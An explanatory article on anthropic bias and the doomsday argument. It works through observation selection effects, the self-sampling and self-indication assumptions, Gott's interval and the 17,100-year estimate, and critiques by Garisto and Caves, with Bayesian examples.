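# Anthropic bias and estimates of how long humanity will last

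## How being an observer can bias estimates of humanity's lifetime

Anthropic bias is an error that arises when people overlook, or wrongly correct for, the fact that evidence only turns up where there is someone to observe it. In the standard illustration, an angler uses a net with six-inch holes to catch a hundred fish from a pond, and all of them are more than six inches long. The catch is not evidence that the pond lacks smaller fish, because they would have slipped through the net however many there were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Anthropic Bias* (2002) with this example, which he credits to the astronomer Arthur Eddington.

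A selection effect occurs when the method of collecting data lets through only part of what was there. In an observation selection effect, the data are filtered by the need for an observer rather than by a limitation of an instrument. All evidence is observed by somebody, so it all comes from times and places where a suitable observer exists. For example, the evolution of intelligent life on Earth doesn't show that it happens on most planets like Earth, because everyone who asks the question comes from a planet where it happened, whether that is true of one such planet in ten or one in a trillion. Asking aliens, if there were any, would not help, since they would all report that intelligent life had evolved on their planet too. As Bostrom notes, the evidence would count only against a hypothesis on which intelligent life was unlikely to appear anywhere at all.

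The subject takes its name from the term "anthropic principle", which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974). Carter argued that humanity's position in the universe must be special at least to the extent that observers can live there. He thought many astronomers had stretched Copernicus's lesson, that we shouldn't assume humans are at the centre of the universe, into a dogma that our position can't be special in any way. One of his illustrations came from a 1961 argument by the physicist Robert Dicke. Physicists had noticed that the expansion rate of the universe roughly matches a number that depends on the strength of gravity, and some took the match for a sign of unknown laws. Dicke pointed out that it follows from ordinary physics if the universe is about as old as a typical star's lifetime. Observers should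 expect to live around that time, he argued, because much earlier there were no heavy elements for living things to form from, and much later few stars will still be shining.

Others soon borrowed the term for quite different ideas, such as the claim that someone designed the universe for human life. In *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter described the original idea as a rule for assigning probabilities before considering the evidence, with no special tie to cosmology. By 2002 Bostrom had counted more than thirty "anthropic principles", many of them with several incompatible definitions. He tried to replace them with one explicit method in *Anthropic Bias*, which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000).

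Observation selection effects influence estimates of how long humanity will last in two ways. The first involves birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births, which by a common estimate is roughly 117 billion for someone born now. If quadrillions of humans are eventually born, people alive today are among the very earliest, but if humanity ends soon, they are fairly typical. According to the doomsday argument, this is a reason to expect a shorter future than other evidence suggests.

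Being an observer can also bias estimates based on humanity's record of survival. People can only look back on a past in which humanity survived, so the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years may be weaker evidence than it seems that natural catastrophes rarely wipe out a species like this one. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, give the example that if humans needed ten million years without an asteroid impact in order to evolve, every human would find ten million such years in the past, however often asteroids strike. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raise the same concern about the survival of the Earth as a whole. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, named the set of catastrophes that observers cannot find in their own past the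 "anthropic shadow".

Ordinary forecasts leave out birth rank as evidence. They do use humanity's survival record, but forecasters may not be justified in relying on it. A person can accept either argument without the other, and each makes the outlook worse if it is sound.

### Bayes' theorem and the two nets

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E comes in:

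P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, found by multiplying each rival hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding the results.

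Suppose the angler thinks there are only two possibilities, and that they are equally probable. Either every fish in the pond is big, or half of them are small. A fine-meshed net brings up three fish at random, and all three are big. If every fish is big, the likelihood of this catch is 1. If half are small, it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. The posterior probability that every fish is big is therefore

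(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/8) = 8/9.

With the coarse net, the same three fish lead to a different answer. That net catches only big fish, so the likelihood is 1 on both hypotheses and the angler's posterior stays at 1/2.

A net that cannot catch small fish can still provide evidence about them. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) gives an example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose the angler knows that whoever made the net designed it to catch every fish in this particular pond. The six-inch holes are then very good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the angler still could not have caught one. The fact that some observation was impossible does not settle what the actual observations show, because that depends on everything the angler knows, including how the net came to have holes of that size.

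### Reasoning as a random observer

Learning anything from a person's birth rank requires a likelihood of having that rank under each hypothesis about how many humans will ever live. It is not obvious that such likelihoods exist, because today's humans were not chosen at random from all the humans who will ever live.

Bostrom's case for treating oneself as a random pick begins with a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but cannot see the colour of their own cells. Each should be 90 percent confident of being in a blue cell. If they all bet on blue, ninety of them win, but if they choose by tossing coins, only about fifty do. If they shared any other level of confidence, a clever bookmaker could take money from the group as a whole for certain. How the prisoners got into their cells makes no difference,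 as long as they know nothing about it that bears on the colour. The reasoning therefore does not require what Bostrom calls a "time-travelling stochastic stork" that drops people into the world at random.

Scientific practice provides another argument for reasoning as if one were a randomly chosen observer. In a large and random enough universe, every observation a human could make gets made somewhere, if only by a freak observer formed by a chance fluctuation. Suppose one theory of such a universe puts the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin and another puts it at 3.1. Astronomers measure 2.7. But both theories make it practically certain that somebody, somewhere, gets that reading, so the fact that somebody did has a likelihood of about 1 on either theory and favours neither. Bostrom finds this absurd, since astronomers plainly do test their theories. The measurement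 does favour the first theory if we ask how probable it is for an observer picked at random, because nearly all observers would get 2.7 on that theory and hardly any would on the other.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) turns this into a general rule that observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all actual past, present and future observers in some group, called the reference class. It is difficult to decide whether that class should include every human, every thinking creature, or only people much like oneself, and the choice can change the result.

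Bostrom later refined the rule to apply to observer-moments, which are short stretches of one observer's experience. This version is the strong self-sampling assumption, or SSSA. Under the SSSA, a man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another should, at any given moment, be two-thirds confident that he is in the first room.

### The Incubator

The number of prisoners in the dungeon is fixed, but hypotheses about humanity's future differ in how many people they imply. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number, so a hypothesis with twice as many observers should get twice the probability, other things equal. Bostrom treats SIA as an addition to SSA, so a calculation under SIA uses both.

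Bostrom's Incubator case shows how they differ. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it makes one room with a black-bearded man inside. On tails it makes two rooms, the first with a black-bearded man inside and the second with a white-bearded man. (Bostrom's version swaps heads and tails, which doesn't affect the argument.) The rooms are dark, and each man knows how the machine works but not the colour of his beard. How confident should a man in one of these rooms be that the coin fell heads?

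Under SSA, the probability of heads is 1/2. The coin is fair, and at least one observer would exist whichever way it fell, so he learns nothing from finding that he exists. Under SIA, the probability is 1/3, because tails produces two observers and heads produces one, so tails gets double weight. Listing the three men who might exist (one if heads, two if tails) and giving each an equal chance of being him leads to the same figure.

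Both answers are plausible. If the machine ran many times, half the tosses would land heads, but only a third of the men it made would exist because of heads, which supports 1/3. Bostrom argues against 1/3 by asking the reader to imagine being in the dark room. Nothing the man can observe there conflicts with heads, because if the coin landed heads, there is one man, and he is that man. Bostrom rejects SIA, but others accept it, partly because of its effect on the doomsday argument.

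Then the lights come on, and the man sees that his beard is black. A white beard would have proved tails, so a black one has to count for heads at least a little. Someone who gave heads the same probability before and after looking would be incoherent. The likelihood of a black beard is 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails, and Bayes' theorem does the rest:

| | Heads, in the dark | Heads, after seeing a black beard |
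|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2 |

Having a black beard here is analogous to having a low birth rank, because the black-bearded man would exist however many others there were. Under SSA, learning that he has a black beard makes the smaller population more probable than the coin's odds. Under SIA, the larger population was more probable before he learned this, and the discovery only returns the probabilities to the coin's odds.

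### From an extinction rate to a lifetime

A different method uses survival records to estimate the extinction rate μ, the chance of extinction per year. If μ is constant, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and the expected lifetime, the area under that curve, is 1/μ. A rate of one in a thousand per year therefore means an expected lifetime of 1,000 years. For mammals, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite median estimates as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or an expected lifetime of roughly 560,000 years per species.

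An expected lifetime is an average, and most species with a constant extinction rate μ die out before reaching it. Only about 37 percent last as long as 1/μ, and half have died out by 0.69/μ, or about 6,900 years at an annual rate of one in ten thousand. The average is even more misleading when nobody knows the rate. A forecaster who gives even odds to annual rates of one in a thousand and one in a million should expect a lifetime of 500,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 1,000,000. Nearly all of that figure comes from the lower rate. Averaging the two rates first and then converting the result to a lifetime would give about 2,000 years.

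The constant rate is an approximation that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adopt because it fits the fossil record of many groups of organisms well. Where the rate varies, one can replace μ with its average over the period. Under a constant rate, a species that has already lasted a million years has the same expected time ahead of it, 1/μ, as one that appeared yesterday. Humanity's age is therefore useful for forecasting only as evidence about the rate.

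Suppose a species has lasted 20,000 years, and its extinction rate is equally likely to be one in ten thousand or one in a million per year. The likelihood of surviving that long is e^(−2), about 0.14, at the higher rate and e^(−0.02), about 0.98, at the lower. The posterior probability of the lower rate is then 88 percent. But suppose also that a species takes at least 20,000 years to produce anyone who can do this calculation. Whoever does it will find a record at least that long, whichever rate is the true one. Tegmark and Bostrom hold that people cannot infer from such a record that fatal events are rare. On their view, the likelihood of such a record is 1 at either rate, so the odds stay even. Thomas thinks anyone is more likely to be around after 20,000 years if the rate is low, and on that view the 88 percent stands.

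## The argument from birth rank

Carter proposed the doomsday argument in 1983 but never published it. The philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler, published the first account. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* traces that account to the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society for May 1989. Leslie later defended the argument in more than a dozen papers and a book, *The End of the World* (1996). Several other people found it independently, including the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, whose 1993 version works differently.

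Leslie based the argument on the principle that, without evidence to the contrary, people should think of their own position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". If humanity went on to spread through the galaxy, he wrote, someone alive today might be among the first 0.00001 percent of humans ever to live.

### The two urns

Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, gives the usual analogy. A man called Mr. Simpson faces two identical urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and in each urn the balls carry numbers from 1 upwards. Simpson tosses a coin to choose an urn, draws a ball from it at random and gets number 7. A draw from the ten-ball urn had a one in ten chance of producing that ball, and a draw from the other urn had a one in a million chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he chose the ten-ball urn is now

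(1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 99.999 percent.

The doomsday argument treats a person's birth rank like the number on the ball:

1. Ordinary evidence about wars, diseases, asteroids and so on gives some prior probability to each possible total number of humans, N.
2. Under SSA, with all N humans as the reference class, the likelihood of having any particular birth rank is 1/N.
3. Someone born now has a birth rank of about 117 billion.
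4. By Bayes' theorem, this rank makes smaller totals more probable than they were on the ordinary evidence, and larger totals less probable.

Bostrom works through a case with only two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose the ordinary evidence gives 5 percent to the smaller total and 95 percent to the larger. A rank of 117 billion is 1,000 times as likely if there are 200 billion humans as if there are 200 trillion, so the posterior probability of the smaller total is

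(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 98 percent.

A total of 200 billion births would leave about 83 billion to come. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and humanity would reach that total in about 550 years.

The 98 percent depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability of 200 billion | Posterior probability of 200 billion |
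|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

The result also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the larger total is 2 trillion instead of 200 trillion, the odds change by a factor of only 10, and a prior of 5 percent rises to about 34 percent.

### How many people have been born

*How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (Kaneda and Haub, 2021) estimates that 117 billion people have been born since 190,000 BCE. There are no demographic data for more than 99 percent of human existence, so the figure depends on assumptions about how many people were alive and how long they lived. Starting the count later lowers the total. Scientific American's article of the same name describes a model that starts with two people 50,000 years ago and gives slightly more than 93 billion. Estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BCE range from 1 million to 20 million, according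 to the Random Lives blog post *How many people have ever lived?* (2026). The post also reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the method behind the 117 billion estimate.

The exact birth rank does not affect the two-hypothesis calculation. Bostrom assumed a rank of 60 billion and got the same 98 percent, because every rank up to 200 billion is 1,000 times as likely on the smaller total. The exact rank matters when the calculation includes a range of totals, some only a little larger than the number of people already born.

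### The general form

Write R for a person's birth rank. The likelihood of that rank, given a total of N humans, is

P(R | N) = 1/N if N ≥ R, and 0 if N < R.

The posterior probability of each total N ≥ R is therefore proportional to its prior probability divided by N. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive the same likelihood from a rule that uses everything a person knows, including their individual memories.

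Someone with no idea of the scale of N might choose a prior proportional to 1/N. This gives equal probability to every doubling, so that a total between 200 and 400 billion is as probable as one between 200 and 400 trillion. Dividing by N again makes the posterior proportional to 1/N², and adding up the probabilities of all totals larger than K times R gives a simple result:

P(N > K × R) = 1/K.

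For a birth rank of 117 billion, the total number of humans who will ever live has a 50 percent chance of exceeding 234 billion and a 5 percent chance of exceeding 2.34 trillion.

A flat prior, which gives every total the same probability, leaves a much higher chance of a large total than the 1/N prior does. If the largest possible total is 200 trillion, the flat prior gives a 99 percent chance that the total exceeds 2.34 trillion, or 20 times the number of people born so far. Taking birth rank into account lowers this chance to 60 percent. On the 1/N prior, the chance falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. *How to Select Observers* (Garisto 2020) shows that with a high enough upper limit, the flat prior keeps the chance of exceeding any given multiple close to 100 percent, even though birth rank makes each total less probable relative to smaller ones.

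Bostrom finds a flat prior implausible because he considers a total of between 100 and 500 billion humans far more probable than a total in an equally wide range starting at 10²⁰. He thinks the prior should be based on the best assessment of threats to human survival, and that people who accept the doomsday argument should use the same prior as people who reject it.

### What the argument assumes

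Bayes' theorem is not in dispute, so the argument stands or falls with the likelihood 1/N and the priors. On Bostrom's analysis, it needs:

- SSA, which supplies the likelihood.
- A reference class that includes people not yet born. Without them, nobody could be unusually early.
- The rejection of SIA, which would favour larger totals by exactly the factor that birth rank counts against them.
- Priors that already contain the ordinary evidence about risks to humanity, but not the evidence of birth rank.

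The urn analogy also leaves out a difficulty. If Simpson insists that the odds are still fifty-fifty, he must nevertheless admit that, before he looked at the ball, the chance of drawing number 7 was one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. But nobody has ever known all the relevant facts about humanity's prospects while having no idea of their own birth rank, so it is harder to say what a person in that position should expect.

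Bostrom tries to construct such a position with extraterrestrials. If scientists believed that humans were one of a million similar species, people would not know their rank among all observers, and SSA would seem to apply. Later evidence that humans were alone would then tell them their rank. Bostrom concludes that the attempt fails, because people would have known their rank among humans, roughly 60 billionth, all along. A sceptic could refuse to treat the ranks within the human species as equally likely and remain consistent. Bostrom calls this a loose end. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already find the likelihood 1/N reasonable.

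### A shift in probability

The likelihood 1/N only changes the odds that a person started with and does not give a probability of extinction. As the last row of the table shows, someone who was 99.999 percent sure of the larger total can remain 99 percent sure of it. Leslie stressed this point, and he hoped the argument would persuade people to work harder on nuclear disarmament and on watching for asteroids, which would improve the prospects that go into the prior.

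The argument concerns how many humans will be born, not when, so even a high posterior for a small total is not a forecast of catastrophe. A much smaller population could survive for a very long time without adding many births. Carter allowed for this in a 2004 talk. He thought human numbers would either fall fairly soon in a catastrophe, probably a man-made one, or go into a gradual decline that would have to start even sooner but could last much longer. Bostrom adds that humans might evolve or engineer themselves into beings who belong to a different reference class, in which case the argument would suggest only that the change will come before vastly more humans have been born. If there will be infinitely many humans, it is unclear what the argument implies, since everyone would be infinitely early.

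### Objections that Bostrom rejects

In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says he has encountered more than a hundred objections to the argument, many of which contradict one another. He thinks the argument fails, but that most of these objections do not correctly identify why.

One of the most common objections is that nobody drew today's humans from an urn. The philosopher Sober (2003) argues in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* that assumptions about sampling are empirical claims with testable consequences. Sowers objects that in true random sampling, every possible sample must be equally probable at the time of the draw. Bostrom's annotated *Preprint archive* replies that the argument presupposes random sampling "only in a metaphorical sense". As in Bostrom's dungeon, the argument depends on what people know about their position,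 not how they came to be in it.

Bostrom also denies that people know too much about themselves to count as random samples. A ball drawn from an urn is still a random sample after someone has read its number and examined it under a microscope. Similarly, if someone who did not know the populations of Sweden and the United States found out that they were Swedish, they would have some evidence that Sweden had more people. Learning their family tree or genome would not weaken that evidence.

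These replies show that the argument doesn't require a literal draw, but not that everyone has to treat all birth ranks as equally likely. According to *Against Self-Location* (2024), both equal and unequal probabilities are permissible when no physical process put a person in one position rather than another. The betting argument from the dungeon doesn't rule out unequal probabilities here, because it relied on a fixed number of prisoners.

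Another objection is that the argument would have misled early humans. A Cro-Magnon who understood it would have expected far fewer people to live than already have. Bostrom accepts this but replies that a method based on probability can mislead people in exceptional positions and still be sound. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90 percent of them will be right.

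The computer scientists Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver argued in 1998 that a good method of inference must do better than tossing a coin, a condition they called "targeting truth". They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 individuals, each of whom guesses that the total will be at most twice their rank. Of these guesses, 501 are right. Bostrom points out that this is still better than chance, and that the margin is small only because Korb and Oliver chose the boldest guess that someone using the argument would accept at even odds. If the guess is raised to three times each individual's rank, 667 are right, and at thirty times, 967 are.

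Korb and Oliver also held that a single sample is too small to make much difference unless one considers only two hypotheses. They tested 2,048 equally probable totals for the number of humans who will ever live, from 1 billion to 2,048 billion, with a birth rank of 60 billion. Bostrom replies that, on their figures, taking birth rank into account cuts the expected total by more than 40 percent.

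The "baby-paradox", which the French computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye first noticed, applies the argument to a single life. Someone who has known about the doomsday argument for one minute is in the first minute of the total time they will know about it. Korb and Oliver claimed that, by the same reasoning, this person should expect to die before they finish reading Korb and Oliver's article. Bostrom replies that this ignores the prior probability of dying so soon. If the chance of dying in the next half hour is one in ten million, even a thousandfold increase raises it only to one in ten thousand.

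He also denies that there should be any increase. The calculation leaves out other people's observer-moments, which also belong in the reference class, and we already know roughly what proportion of human lives are long and short. Most observer-moments belong to long lives, so having one is evidence of a long life. This exactly offsets the evidence of a short life from being at an early moment. Bostrom's "no-outsider requirement" is the rule that the calculation must include everyone in the reference class.

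### Selecting a world or selecting a person

Garisto accepts SSA for most of his analysis but argues that the doomsday effect depends on how the observer is selected. He imagines a prison with two full cellblocks, a small one with two cells and a large one with six. A prisoner who learns that she is in cell number 2 knows that each block has one such cell. She should therefore give the small block a probability of 1/2, the same as if someone had picked a block at random.

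Now suppose that a warden picks one of the blocks at random and then picks a random prisoner inside it, without noting which block it was. If the prisoner comes from cell 2, the probability of the small block is

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6) = 3/4.

The answer depends on whether a block is chosen before a person, not on whether the things selected are people or objects. If all eight prisoners are in the cafeteria and the warden picks one at random, the answer goes back to 1/2. Garisto calls a selection a "Pick" when the block is chosen first, as in Simpson's draw from the urns, and a "Be" when an observer simply finds herself in a block that no one had to choose.

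Garisto finds no doomsday effect if short-lived and long-lived worlds both exist, because no one chooses a world for people before they are born. The effect returns if only one of the two kinds can exist. If the prison's blocks are either all small or all large, and the prisoner considers these equally likely, being in cell 2 again makes small blocks three times as probable as large ones.

There are also intermediate cases. Suppose that many worlds exist, that the long-lived ones contain 1,000 times as many people as the short-lived ones, and that the fraction of short-lived worlds is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Garisto's formula then multiplies the odds of being in a short-lived world by about 6. If only one world exists, and it is either short-lived or long-lived, the factor is 1,000.

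Garisto lists four conditions that together would produce a doomsday effect:

- The world's present age can be separated from all the other evidence, which goes into the prior.
- We are typical of observers throughout the world's lifetime, including in the questions we ask.
- The world has exactly one true lifetime.
- The prior falls as the lifetime gets longer.

He finds all but the last somewhat unreasonable. The annual risk of extinction depends on the date, since it was surely higher in the early days of nuclear weapons, and nobody before 1763 could have put the question in terms of Bayes' theorem. He argues that assuming a single true lifetime leaves out other inhabited planets, copies of the Earth and other futures of this Earth.

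Bostrom's reply that no literal draw is necessary doesn't answer Garisto's argument, because Garisto has already granted SSA. The argument also weakens Bostrom's reply about early humans. In any history, long or short, 90 percent of people are not in the first tenth. But if short and long histories both exist, each contains one person with a rank of exactly 117 billion. If all of those people guessed "short", the fraction who were right would be the fraction of histories that are short.

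Bostrom and Garisto reason the same way about the baby paradox, though. Both find no shift when short and long cases exist in known proportions. Bostrom adds that merely suspecting that other civilizations exist does not remove the effect if we have no idea how many of them are short-lived. Garisto's factor of 6 supports this, but also shows how much weaker the effect can become.

Bostrom and Garisto therefore agree on most of the arithmetic and disagree about which case humanity is in. If humanity has a single future and we don't know how many people it contains, Garisto's formula gives the same factor of 1,000 as Bostrom's example. None of Bostrom's replies covers the case where the Earth has many futures that all happen, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

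## Gott's interval and the 17,100-year estimate

Gott's version of the doomsday argument gives a range of years directly, whereas the Carter-Leslie version only revises odds already estimated from other evidence. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993) assumed only that a person alive today is a random intelligent observer. He concluded with 95 percent confidence that *Homo sapiens* will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total.

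His rule applies to anything with a beginning and an end. Suppose that a process has lasted for a time t so far, and that there is nothing special about the present moment. The present is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the process's whole duration, so there is a 95 percent chance that it falls in the middle 95 percent. At the start of that middle stretch, one-fortieth of the duration has passed, and the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of the stretch, only one-fortieth remains, and the future is 1/39 as long as the past. This gives

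t/39 < future duration < 39t, with 95 percent confidence.

By the same reasoning, the probability that a process's future is at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y). Any process therefore has an even chance of continuing for at least as long as it has already lasted.

Gott thought of the rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that he had a 50 percent chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's history, in which case it would last another two years and eight months to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the 95 percent version of the rule gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

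Gott allows some exceptions to his rule. *The Doomsday Argument* notes that he accepts that a wedding guest can't use it to forecast how long the marriage will last, because guests come specifically to see the marriage begin.

### The 17,100-year figure

Bischoff (2026), in *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years*, an article for Scientific American, describes a similar calculation that uses births instead of years:

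1. If a person's birth rank is equally likely to be anywhere between the first and the last, there is a 95 percent chance that it is not in the first 5 percent.
2. In that case, the 117 billion people born so far make up more than 5 percent of the total, and the total is less than 20 × 117 billion, or 2.34 trillion.
3. That leaves at most 2.22 trillion births to come.
4. At about 130 million births a year, those would take 17,100 years.

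The birth rate is realistic. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, from the same month, uses 132 million births a year, which would lower the estimate only from 17,100 to about 16,800 years.

The 17,100-year figure is an upper limit. The same method gives humanity an even chance of ending within 900 years, the time another 117 billion births would take. Scientific American also gives ranges with a lower limit, with a 50 percent chance that the last birth will come between 295 and 2,659 years from now and an 80 percent chance that it will come between 98 and 7,977 years.

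### Counting years or counting births

Gott's 7.8 million years and Bischoff's 17,100 years are not directly comparable because Gott leaves out 2.5 percent of the probability at each end, while Bischoff leaves out 5 percent at one end. Applying a one-sided limit to humanity's age of 200,000 years gives a maximum total of 20 × 200,000, or 4 million years. That leaves 3.8 million more years, which is still 222 times Bischoff's figure.

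| | Counting years | Counting births, at 130 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% interval | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 23 to 35,100 years |
| One-sided 95% limit | 3.8 million years | 17,100 years |
| Chance of ending within 100 years | 0.05% | 10% |
| Chance of ending within 17,100 years | 8% | 95% |

The difference comes entirely from population growth. Both one-sided limits allow the future to be 19 times as large as the past. But 117 billion births over 200,000 years is an average of 585,000 a year. Today's rate is 222 times higher, and at that rate 117 billion births would take 900 years.

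A randomly chosen year of human history would almost certainly fall in prehistory, but a randomly chosen person would probably have lived much later. According to *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, the middle person in the order of births so far was a subsistence farmer living around AD 180. Half of all births have therefore happened in the last 1 percent of humanity's existence.

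If Gott is a random observer, he is more likely to live when there are many observers. The present is then not a random moment in humanity's history, which is a problem for his interval. Bostrom therefore argues in *The Doomsday Argument* that the rule has to use a "population clock", which advances one unit with each birth. Under SSA, counting births is better than counting years, and the interval's millions of years have little support.

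### If births fall

Converting a limit on total births into a number of years requires an assumption about future birth rates. If births halved to 65 million a year and stayed there, the 17,100-year estimate would double to 34,200 years. At 13 million births a year, it would be 171,000 years.

If births kept falling, humanity might never reach the limit. With a decline of 1 percent a year, only about 13 billion more people would be born, and the total would level off near 130 billion. Births would drop below one a year after about 1,900 years. Humanity would die out well before the 17,100 years had passed, more than 2 trillion births short of the limit.

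If the number of births per year grows, humanity reaches a given total sooner. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* gives the example of a farmer in Mesopotamia in 2000 BC, when 25 billion people had been born and there were about 8.6 million births a year. The rule would have given the farmer even odds that the total would stay below 50 billion. At a constant birth rate, humanity would have reached that number around AD 900, but with growth, the post's date is about 219 BC.

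### The hidden prior

Gott's argument starts from a probability for the present age, given the total duration, and ends with a probability for the total duration, given the present age. Getting from the first to the second requires Bayes' theorem, which needs a prior. P. Buch pointed this out in a letter to *Nature* and supplied a prior that leads to Gott's rule.

Write T for the total duration. If the present is a random moment, the likelihood of any particular age t is 1/T, as long as T is at least t. With a prior proportional to 1/T, the calculation is the same as the one for birth ranks with a 1/N prior, and the result is

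P(T > K × t) = 1/K.

Setting K to 1 + Y gives Gott's rule. The 17,100-year figure therefore comes from a special case of the Carter-Leslie version that assumes the 1/N prior.

Buch objected that the probabilities in a 1/T prior add up to infinity. Gott replied that the posterior probabilities add up to 1, as they should, and defended the prior as suitable for someone who knows nothing about how long the process might last.

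But the prior strongly affects the estimated probabilities of the unlikely outcomes that matter most for humanity's long-term future. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, Gott put the probability that humans will colonize the galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonization would mean at least a billion times as many people in the future as in the past. He did not use any information about rockets, economics or the distance between stars to make this estimate.

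### Caves's criticism

The physicist Carlton Caves read about Gott's predictions in *The New Yorker* and set out to find the flaw in them. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the example of a prisoner in a room that will fill with poison gas when a 30-minute timer runs out. The prisoner wakes to find the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives a 50 percent chance of at least another 20 minutes, but only ten minutes remain on the timer. The rule would also give a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150.

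Caves accepts that the rule is correct for a process whose age nobody has looked up. If the prisoner couldn't see the timer, the present would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the 30 minutes. But the rule cannot give a number of years without the age, and once the age is known, the forecast depends on what else the person knows about how long such things last.

This also explains the rule's best-known success. In 1993 Gott predicted how much longer 44 New York stage shows would run. By the time he published a book in 2001, 37 had closed, all within his limits, as Scientific American reports. He had chosen the shows without regard to their ages. In a large sample chosen that way, about 95 percent will be in the middle 95 percent of their runs, whatever makes shows close. That doesn't mean a show that has run for ten years has an even chance of running for another ten. The limits were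 also very wide, ranging from 100 days to 415 years for *Cats*.

To test Gott's rule with dogs, Caves collected the ages of 24 pets belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. The rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would die before then, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. By his rule, Gott should have expected to win $3,000 overall. Gott thought the bet was biased against him and told Physics World, "I don't do bets." Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that all six dogs had died and that he would have won every bet.

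Gott defended the rule by saying that it applies to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. Caves did choose the dogs for which the rule was most likely to fail. But Gott had used the rule for the Berlin Wall and the human species, and in both cases he had chosen the subject and knew its age before applying the rule.

Caves also objects to the prior. Suppose a wall is equally likely to last 10 years or 100 years, and a traveller visits the site at a random time over many centuries. The traveller is ten times as likely to find the wall standing if it lasts 100 years. The traveller then learns that the wall is eight years old, which is ten times as likely if it lasts 10 years, so the odds are even again. Together, finding the wall and learning its age rule out durations shorter than eight years but otherwise leave the traveller's original odds unchanged.

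Buch's derivation includes the second factor but omits the first. With both included, Gott's rule follows only from a prior proportional to 1/T², which becomes 1/T once the traveller finds the process under way. Caves shows that this prior is right for someone who knows of no timescale on which the process might end. He argues that the rule is a poor choice whenever such a timescale is known, not that it is always wrong.

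On this prior, a species' extinction rate is 1 divided by its age. For humanity, that is one in 200,000 a year, or five per million years. This is nearly three times the rate of 1.8 per million years that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals. On the population clock, the same prior implies a current rate of one in 900 a year. Neither figure is based on any information about what might cause extinction.

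### What Bostrom accepts and rejects

Bostrom considers Gott's version incorrect, and he published both of Caves's main objections in 1997, before Caves found them independently. In *The Doomsday Argument*, he imagines a terrorist who has loaded a truck with explosives and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight. The terrorist would be foolish to forecast the monument's future from its age of nearly 4,000 years. Gott could limit the rule to cases where people have no other relevant information, but then it would not apply to humanity, about which people know a great deal.

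The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about population growth. If a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, another doubling is more likely than a sudden halving, so the colony's history supports a large future total. The comparison is weaker for humans now that annual births have stopped growing quickly, but it shows that a birth rank alone leaves out a lot of relevant information.

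Bostrom also objects that finding a process under way may itself be evidence that it lasts a long time, as with the traveller and the wall. He thinks Gott's method works only if the period in which the observation could have happened always coincides with the life of the process.

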